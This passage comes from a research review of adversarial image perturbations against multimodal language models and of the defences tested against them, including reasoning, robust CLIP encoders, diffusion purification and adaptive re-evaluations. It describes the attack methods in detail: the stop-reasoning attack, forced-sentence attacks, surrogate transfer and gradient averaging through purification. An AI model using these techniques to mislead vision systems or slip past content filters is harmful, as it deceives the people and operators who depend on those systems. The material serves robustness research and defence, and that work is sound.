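Using more than five rewordings didn't improve accuracy. In a version of PDA without the simpler questions, LLaVA-1.5 scored 49.2% with three rewordings, 53.2% with five, 53.0% with seven and 52.2% with nine. The paper attributes this partly to longer prompts, but in this version the model answers each rewording separately. A simpler explanation is that the model makes the same errors across rewordings.

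Xu, Luo and Liu also computed perturbations on LLaVA and sent the perturbed images to three commercial models. PDA raised accuracy on ImageNet-D from 67% to 76% for GPT-5, from 61% to 70% for Claude and from 67% to 72% for Gemini. But the paper doesn't give these scores for clean images, so the perturbations may have had little effect on the models. PDA improved LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 13 points even on clean ImageNet-D images, so it may just be a better way to ask these questions. It is also slower, taking 15.5 seconds per image instead of 4.5 on the larger version of LLaVA-1.5.

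Another option is to put the right answer in the prompt. Cui and colleagues found that this restored much of the lost accuracy, but their attack didn't account for the extra text. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, recomputed the attack for each prompt. In one example, they used the prompt to tell the model that a round soccer ball was in the grass and that it should trust this text over the image, while the attacker tried to make the model call the ball a cube. Across 12 such tests on LLaVA-1.5 at 16/255, PGD needed an average of 5.7 steps to succeed without the description and 7.0 with the description repeated five times.

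### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can ask other models to do the same. *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this protects three early open models from white-box attacks at 16/255. The models answered multiple-choice questions about photos, with or without an instruction to write at least three sentences of reasoning first.

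The first of three attacks, the answer attack, lowers the score of the correct letter. The rationale attack does the same and also pushes the reasoning away from what the model wrote about the clean image. The stop-reasoning attack pushes the model towards a wrong letter and raises the probability that its reply begins with "The answer is", so that it skips the reasoning.

The table shows accuracy on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require common sense. Wang, Han and colleagues tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly with reasoning, so its clean accuracy with reasoning is 100%.

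| Model | No reasoning, clean | No reasoning, answer attack | Reasoning, answer attack | Reasoning, rationale attack | Reasoning, stop-reasoning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT4 | 61.4% | 0.8% | 16.1% | 29.1% | 2.9% |
| OpenFlamingo | 34.8% | 3.5% | 11.1% | 10.8% | 5.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 92.2% | 0.7% | 36.2% | 21.9% | 12.0% |

Reasoning helped LLaVA-1.5 considerably against the answer attack. OpenFlamingo's apparent gain comes from how the researchers chose the questions. It kept 10% of its clean accuracy without reasoning (3.5 out of 34.8) and 11% with reasoning.

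The attack is also harder to compute when the model reasons, because the reasoning changes as the image changes. To save time, Wang, Han and colleagues updated the model's text only every ten steps, so most steps used a gradient computed from reasoning the model might no longer produce. Some of the protection may therefore come from a less accurate attack.

The stop-reasoning attack removes most of the benefit of reasoning, which protects a model only if the attacker can't prevent it. A system could reject replies that lack reasoning, but Wang, Han and colleagues found that this produced many false alarms because models often skip the reasoning for simple images. Developers could force the model to reason, which would block this attack but not the other two.

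*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) suggests another reason why skipping the reasoning helps the attacker. It suppressed the reasoning of several newer models by inserting an empty thought, "Okay let's see", and their answers became less certain on all the datasets, even with unperturbed images. A less certain answer should take a smaller perturbation to change.

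When the answer attack succeeded, the written reasoning usually changed to support the wrong answer, even though the attack didn't target the reasoning. This happened in 84% of cases for OpenFlamingo, 98% for LLaVA-1.5 and 100% for MiniGPT4. In one example, the model described an attacked photo of a panda as a black-and-white photograph of a bison and then answered "bison".

### Longer reasoning on the same images

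In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) studied whether OpenAI's o1 models become harder to attack when they reason for longer. Most of the study is about text, where the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero. For images, they gave a version of o1 a list of labels and had it classify the pictures in Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photos that Dong and colleagues had perturbed, with a budget of 16/255, to mislead Google's Bard.

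According to McDonald and colleagues, longer reasoning lowered the attack success rate on o1 only a little, from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown, or about 14 images out of 200. The rate counts every wrong label as a success, including any that the model would have given for the clean photo. Accuracy on the clean photos also rose with more reasoning, so part of the improvement may just be better classification.

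Nobody had optimized these images against o1, so the results don't show how it would perform under a stronger attack. Zaremba and colleagues mention special prompting in the image experiments but don't give the prompt, which makes the result hard to reproduce.

McDonald and colleagues repeated the test on open models. The three models in the table are all versions of LLaVA-1.5, and each chooses from 30 labels. FARE and Delta2 were trained to resist perturbations, and Delta2 received much more of this training.

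| Model | Clean, direct answer | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, direct answer | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

For ordinary LLaVA-1.5, reasoning removed 41% of the errors on clean photos but only 10% of those on attacked photos. For Delta2, it removed 28% and 29%. McDonald and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps against attacks only if the model is already fairly robust. The pattern supports this, though 200 photos are too few to rule out a real gain for LLaVA-1.5. (Its p-value was 0.042, and the paper required less than 0.01.)

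Larger models didn't do better. When the models had to choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, reasoning raised Llama 3.2 Vision 90B's accuracy on the attacked photos from 27.0% to 27.5%, and Qwen2.5-VL 72B's from 13.0% to 18.0%. InternVL 3.5, an open reasoning model, gained little from thousands of extra words of reasoning at first, but gained a lot after the researchers retrained its vision encoder to resist perturbations.

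### Contradictions and missing information

Reasoning can use only what the encoder passes on. Let $Y$ be the true label, $Z$ the features that the encoder produces from the attacked image, and $A$ the model's final answer to a fixed question. The answer depends on the image only through the features, so

$$I(A;Y) \le I(Z;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. This is the data processing inequality from information theory. Longer reasoning can't raise this limit.

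An attack can succeed without removing all the information about the true label. The features of an altered dog photo may suggest a cat overall but still contain traces of a collar, a lead and a long snout. A model that responds immediately may answer "cat", but if it first lists the details in its reasoning, they may contradict that label.

McDonald and colleagues give one example where extended reasoning helped and one where it didn't. They had the three versions of LLaVA describe an attacked photo of an American coot, a black water bird, and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick a label from the description alone. LLaVA-1.5 described an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" with or without extended reasoning. The Delta2 version described a black bird, possibly a duck. From that description, Claude chose "redshank", another bird, without extended reasoning and the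 correct label, "American coot", with it. Over the whole set, extended reasoning didn't improve Claude's accuracy on LLaVA-1.5's descriptions.

Longer reasoning can also add detail to a mistake. For an attacked photo of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the ordinary InternVL 3.5's reasoning mentioned the snout four times, described it as absent, and led to the wrong label. The retrained version's reasoning mentioned the snout 28 times and led to the correct label.

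In some newer models, the intermediate steps may have little effect on the answer. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* tests models that reason in vectors instead of words. The paper reports that replacing these vectors with zeros barely changed the accuracy of the multimodal models, and that small pixel perturbations could still mislead them.

The information that the encoder loses is usually still in the photo, since a person can see the dog. A model might recover some of it by cropping or enlarging part of the image and encoding it again. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, tested models that choose the most relevant region, then process both the crop and the full image. Over 12 kinds of image damage, four of them adversarial attacks, these models lost an average of 26.3% of their clean accuracy, compared with 18.6%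 for the same models without cropping. They were still more accurate in 79 of 96 comparisons because they started from a higher accuracy. The weak point was the choice of region, since a damaged image can lead the model to crop the background instead of the dog.

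## Experiments with defences

In tests by McDonald and colleagues, longer reasoning helped against attacked images mainly when the vision encoder had already been trained to resist perturbations. Many defences therefore retrain the encoder, and some also retrain the language model. Others leave the model unchanged and try to remove the perturbation from the image first. All of these defences can make a model less accurate on unattacked images, so a gain under attack means little unless that accuracy is also known.

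### Retraining CLIP

Adversarial fine-tuning trains a pretrained network further on perturbed images. TeCoA, a 2023 method, does this for CLIP with labelled ImageNet photos. Each training step uses PGD to search for a perturbation that makes CLIP score a wrong label highest, then adjusts the encoder's weights so that the correct label scores highest again.

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out two problems with using TeCoA in a multimodal language model. The training uses only ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so it may distort the features of everything else. It also relies on cosine similarity, which does not depend on vector length, so the vectors can grow or shrink during training. LLaVA's language model is sensitive to such changes.

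Their own method, FARE, uses no labels. It tries to keep the embedding of a perturbed image (the vector that the encoder outputs for it) close to the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\right\|_2^2.$$

Here $\phi_{\text{org}}$ is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and $\phi$ is the new one. PGD searches for the image $z$ within the budget whose embedding is furthest from the original embedding of $x$, and training then adjusts the weights of $\phi$ to bring the two closer. The clean image $x$ is one of the allowed values of $z$, so a small loss also means that the new encoder gives clean images almost the same embeddings as the old one. A developer can then put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining anything else.

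Keeping the embeddings close also preserves CLIP's own classifications. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that, for any text with embedding $\psi(t)$,

$$\left|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\text{org}}(x),\psi(t))\right| \le \frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}.$$

The fine-tuning takes two passes through ImageNet, or about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 with five encoders. The attacks run through the full model. The POPE column gives the mean F1 score on yes-or-no questions about objects.

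| Vision encoder | VQA v2, clean | VQA v2, 2/255 | VQA v2, 4/255 | POPE, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 84.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 66.9% | 33.8% | 21.8% | 75.9% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% | 80.8% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% | 72.2% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% | 76.3% |

Both methods help a lot, but under attacks at 4/255, even the best encoder in the table leaves LLaVA-1.5 with less than half of its original accuracy. When both methods train at 4/255, FARE is no better than TeCoA on attacked VQA v2 images, but it lowers accuracy less on clean ones.

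Schlarmann and colleagues didn't attack the POPE images, so the POPE scores measure only how much the defence reduces performance on clean images. With the stronger FARE encoder, LLaVA-1.5's lead over a model that always answers "yes" shrinks from 17.8 points to 9.6. They describe this as hallucination, but they don't report how often the model answers "yes", so it may instead be missing more objects.

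Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA-1.5 output six chosen sentences, using 25 images for each sentence and 10,000 attack steps per image. With perturbations of up to 4/255, the attack always succeeded with the original CLIP encoder and never with the stronger FARE encoder. This doesn't show that a yes-or-no answer would be safe, because forcing an exact sentence is much harder than turning a "no" into a "yes".

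Attacks computed on the original CLIP had almost no effect on a model with a FARE encoder. Under these attacks, LLaVA-1.5's caption score was 3.1 with the original CLIP and 115.5 with the weaker FARE encoder, about as high as the original model's score on clean photos. But an attacker can download the FARE encoder and use it as the surrogate. Mei and colleagues found that perturbations computed on a robustly trained CLIP transfer better to other models, so publishing robust encoders also helps attackers.

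### Encoders that learn from far more perturbed images

FARE's encoder has to stay close to the original CLIP, which limits how much it can change. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) drops this requirement. It uses two large encoders that other researchers had trained on perturbed web images with matching texts, and then on perturbed ImageNet photos. The larger one has a billion parameters, compared with 304 million for LLaVA's CLIP. The existing LLaVA can't use its features, so Malik and colleagues trained the connecting layer and the language model to work with them.

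Under attack at 4/255, the model with the larger encoder scored 49.3% on VQA v2, compared with 28.9% for FARE. At 8/255, the scores were 34.5% and 22.0%. None of the 75 attempts to make the model output a chosen sentence succeeded at 8/255, while 9 of 75 succeeded against FARE. On clean POPE questions, the model's mean F1 was 82.9%, higher than FARE's 77.7% but lower than the original CLIP's 86.3%.

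The robust encoders made models much worse at reading text. On clean images from TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photos, accuracy was 44.1% with CLIP, 33.4% with FARE and 24.3% with another robust encoder. Robust encoders can also do worse than CLIP on ordinary poor-quality photos, which could matter more than attacks for a self-driving car. As fog in an image went from light to heavy, the caption score fell by 14% with CLIP, 57% with the large robust encoder and 84% with FARE.

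One compromise is to give the model both encoders, using CLIP for detail and the robust one for safety. This restored the clean scores but removed nearly all the protection. Under a simpler attack at 4/255, the caption score was 93.2 with the robust encoder alone, 12.4 with CLIP alone and 18.1 with both. The attacker only has to corrupt CLIP's features, and the language model evidently doesn't learn to ignore them.

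### Training the whole model

Malik, Naseer and Khan took this further in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (June 2026), using an encoder the same size as LLaVA's CLIP that was trained on perturbed web images and their texts, without the later ImageNet training. They first trained LLaVA with this encoder in the usual way. In another version, they also perturbed the images during the last stage of training, using three PGD steps at 4/255, and trained the model to answer correctly despite the perturbations.

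The table shows the average accuracy on four sets of questions about images. The stronger attack tries to steer the model away from each of several correct answers, then repeats the attack at higher numerical precision on the images where it failed.

| Model | Clean | Single attack, 8/255 | Stronger attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 54.6% | 12.5% | 0% |
| FARE encoder | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
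| Robust encoder, usual training | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| Robust encoder, adversarial training | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

The paper's headline gain is 11.7 points (25.9% versus 14.2%) under the stronger attack, and the gain under the single attack is 6.6 points. Adversarial training of the language model adds 4.3 points under the stronger attack but lowers accuracy on clean images by 2.5 points. Even with this training, the model loses 39% of its clean accuracy at 8/255, half the perturbation budget that most tests of commercial models use.

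The comparison with FARE changes both the encoder's training and the language model's. The encoder probably accounts for most of the improvement. When Malik and colleagues trained the whole model in the same way but used a smaller encoder that had been trained only on perturbed ImageNet photos, accuracy under the stronger attack was 10.1%, lower than FARE's.

Adversarial training of the language model failed with the original CLIP encoder. Clean accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under the stronger attack stayed at zero. The encoder's features apparently change so much under attack that the language model can't learn anything useful from them. With the robust encoder, the training worked best when the encoder's weights were fixed. Training the encoder as well reduced the caption score under the stronger attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

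### Cleaning the image

Purification tries to remove the perturbation before the model receives the image. DiffPure, which Xu, Dai and colleagues tested against UnivIntruder, uses a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noise into realistic pictures step by step. It first adds random noise to the attacked image $x_{\text{adv}}$:

$$x(t) = \sqrt{\alpha(t)}\,x_{\text{adv}} + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\;\eta,$$

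where $\eta$ is random noise and $\alpha(t)$ falls from 1 at $t = 0$ to almost 0 at $t = 1$. The diffusion model then removes the noise. With any luck, the perturbation disappears along with it, since realistic photos don't contain such patterns.

Adding more noise removes the perturbation more reliably but also destroys more details, which the diffusion model then replaces with invented ones. DiffPure always stops adding noise at the same diffusion time, $t = 0.075$ in its standard setting. With the usual scaling of pixel values, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 32 on the scale from 0 to 255, which is enough to mask a perturbation of 4/255 but also small print.

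Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, designed DiffCAP, a version of diffusion purification that chooses the amount of noise for each image. It adds noise in small steps and computes a CLIP embedding after each one. When two successive embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, it stops adding noise and the diffusion model cleans the image. The idea is that a perturbed image is unstable, so a little noise changes its embedding a lot. Once the embedding settles, the perturbation has probably lost its effect.

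The table shows accuracy for LLaVA-1.5. JPEG-DL is a trainable form of JPEG compression, and the FARE encoder is the one trained at 4/255.

| Defence | VQA v2, clean | VQA v2, 4/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.0% | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| JPEG-DL | 68.8% | 45.8% | 34.6% | 21.1% |
| DiffPure | 67.3% | 66.0% | 20.9% | 22.2% |
| DiffCAP | 70.3% | 68.5% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
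| FARE encoder | 68.3% | 30.5% | 27.6% | 10.9% |

DiffCAP recovers nearly all the lost performance on VQA v2 and takes about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 2.3 for DiffPure. Performance again suffers most on questions about text in images. Yes-or-no questions about objects don't seem to suffer, as cleaning unattacked POPE images raised the F1 scores of a larger LLaVA-1.5 by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

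DiffCAP also remained effective at 16/255, keeping LLaVA-1.5's caption score at 109.7, compared with 115.5 for clean photos without a defence. With JPEG-DL, the score was 106.4 at 2/255 but fell to 5.0 at 16/255.

However, the comparison with FARE is unfair. The attacker in the FARE row computed the perturbations on the model with the FARE encoder, while the attacker in the purification rows didn't know that anyone would clean the image. Schlarmann and colleagues' transfer test is a closer match because its images also came from an attack on the undefended model. In that test, the weaker FARE encoder had a caption score of 115.5 at 4/255, almost the same as DiffCAP's 116.9.

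Fu and colleagues also prove that enough added noise makes the original label the most likely one again, provided that the classifier is good at recognizing noisy copies of the clean image. The proof gives little assurance about the amounts of noise they use. Suppose the classifier gets 90% of the noisy copies right, and the attacker changes every value of a 224 by 224 image by 4/255. By their formula, $t$ must then be at least 0.56, which reduces the picture's contrast to about a fifth of the original, whereas DiffCAP typically stops before $t$ reaches 0.075.

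Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)*, clean images by adding noise rather than removing it. Their method measures how much attention the language model gives each part of the image while producing the first word of its answer. An attack changes this pattern, so F3 adjusts the pixels to move it back towards that of the clean image. In a preliminary test, an attack reduced InstructBLIP's score on 1,000 questions from 76.0 to 24.9, and restoring the clean image's attention pattern raised it to 45.9. A defender doesn't have the clean image, so F3 estimates its pattern from a randomly perturbed copy of the attacked image.

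### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence can look effective simply because the attack didn't take it into account. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows exactly how the defence works and designs the attack to defeat it.

Purification creates two difficulties for such an attacker. Computing a gradient through dozens of denoising steps is expensive, and the noise is different each time. The usual answer to the first is to run the real cleaning step on the image but compute the gradient as if cleaning had left the image unchanged. For the second, the attacker averages the gradient over several runs:

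$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_{\hat x_i} L\left(f(\hat x_i), y\right), \qquad \hat x_i = D_i(x+\delta),$$

where $D_i$ is the cleaning step with its $i$-th set of random numbers.

Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP this way at 8/255, and LLaVA-1.5 still scored 66.9% on VQA v2, compared with 69.9% on cleaned photos that hadn't been attacked. But the attack was probably weak. It used only 50 steps and three runs per gradient, and was tested on only 100 images per dataset. Averaging over three runs even made it slightly less effective than using one run, which left accuracy at 65.4%. In the same test, a non-adaptive attack reduced the undefended model's accuracy only to 23.4%, although the paper's main attack had reduced it to zero with half the budget.

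### The multi-scale ensemble and its re-evaluation

A defence for conventional classifiers shows how much a determined attacker can change the result. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) starts from the observation that human eyes constantly move and see an object at many levels of sharpness. Its classifier receives each CIFAR photo at four resolutions at once (32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide), with random noise, shifts and colour changes.

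They also noticed that an attack that fools a network's final layer often leaves the earlier layers mostly right. They therefore let many layers vote on the label, using a rule called CrossMax that keeps any one layer from deciding the outcome. If $Z_{ic}$ is layer $i$'s score for label $c$, the rule computes

$$Z'_{ic} = Z_{ic} - \max_{c'} Z_{ic'}, \qquad Z''_{ic} = Z'_{ic} - \max_{i'} Z'_{i'c},$$

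and then gives each label its $k$-th highest value of $Z''$ across the layers, with $k = 3$ in the published code. One badly fooled layer can't win the vote for its label alone.

Without any adversarial training, the classifier labelled about 72% of attacked CIFAR-10 photos correctly, and about 48% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. The attack was AutoAttack, the standard combination, at 8/255. These results were close to or above the best of the time. Attacks on the classifier also tended to produce changes that people could recognize as the target, which usually happens only with robust models. (The same multi-resolution idea helps attackers, too. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used it to compute perturbations that transfer to large multimodal models.)

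Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that AutoAttack had failed because of gradient masking. The randomness and the voting rule made the classifier's error vary so sharply between neighbouring images that the gradient no longer pointed towards a successful perturbation, although such perturbations still existed. To test this, they rebuilt the last layer so that every photo was certain to have a successful perturbation nearby, and the original attack found it in only 60% of cases.

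Their own attack used known techniques. They computed the perturbations on a copy of the classifier that averaged the layers' scores instead of using CrossMax, then transferred them to the original classifier. The table shows how accuracy fell as they improved the attack, with the perturbation limit fixed at 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
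| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging, steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Combining this with another adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 10.9% and 13.6%. The tests used only 100 photos per dataset, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues needed up to 100 runs per gradient, compared with three in the DiffCAP test, so DiffCAP has not yet been tested against an attack this strong.

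The first version of the re-evaluation, from November 2024, reported an accuracy near zero, but its code had a serious mistake. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the code ran the attack up to 20 times in a row and measured each new perturbation from the previous result instead of from the clean photo, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the figures above come from their corrected version. They now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program, a precaution that would take other researchers almost no effort.

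Fort also reports a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the classifier that uses all 54 layers. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the strongest models from the original paper because they weren't public. The two sides still disagree about how robust the best version is, but neither figure is close to 48%.

Fort argues that some of the remaining errors shouldn't count against the classifier. At a lecture, he showed two attacked photos and a short list of labels, and most of the audience made the same mistakes as the classifier, labelling a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. Two photos are too few to tell how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations looked like the target.

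### What an outside user can do

Only the developer of a commercial model can replace its vision encoder, train it on perturbed images or change how its layers produce an answer. F3 also needs access to the model's attention and gradients, so a customer of GPT-4o or Claude can't use it.

A customer can clean an image before uploading it. DiffCAP is suitable because it uses a public CLIP encoder to determine when to stop, and this encoder doesn't have to match the one in the commercial model. But Fu and colleagues tested it only on open models. Adding random noise is even simpler. Malik, Naseer and Khan found that it raised LLaVA's accuracy under attack from near zero to about the level of robust models, with little loss on unattacked images. The noise still helped when the attacker averaged over random noise, but not against a fully adaptive attacker with full access to the system.

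That weakness may be acceptable for someone who downloads a suspicious picture from the web, because whoever made the picture can't know what each viewer will do to it. A company that runs a content filter is in a worse position, since attackers can upload one version after another until one gets through.

Warning the model in the prompt is easy but barely helps. In the *Robust-LLaVA* tests, Malik and colleagues told LLaVA that the image might contain an adversarial perturbation. This raised its caption score under a 4/255 attack from 3.0 to 5.0, compared with about 126 for clean photos. Voting over answers to paraphrased questions also requires no access to the model's internals, and it did better, though in separate tests.

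Cleaning can also remove the attacker's label without restoring the correct one, as often happened when DiffPure cleaned UnivIntruder's images for conventional classifiers. If the attacker's label was "hen", a model may correctly answer that the cleaned photo doesn't show a hen, but still give a wrong answer when asked what it shows.
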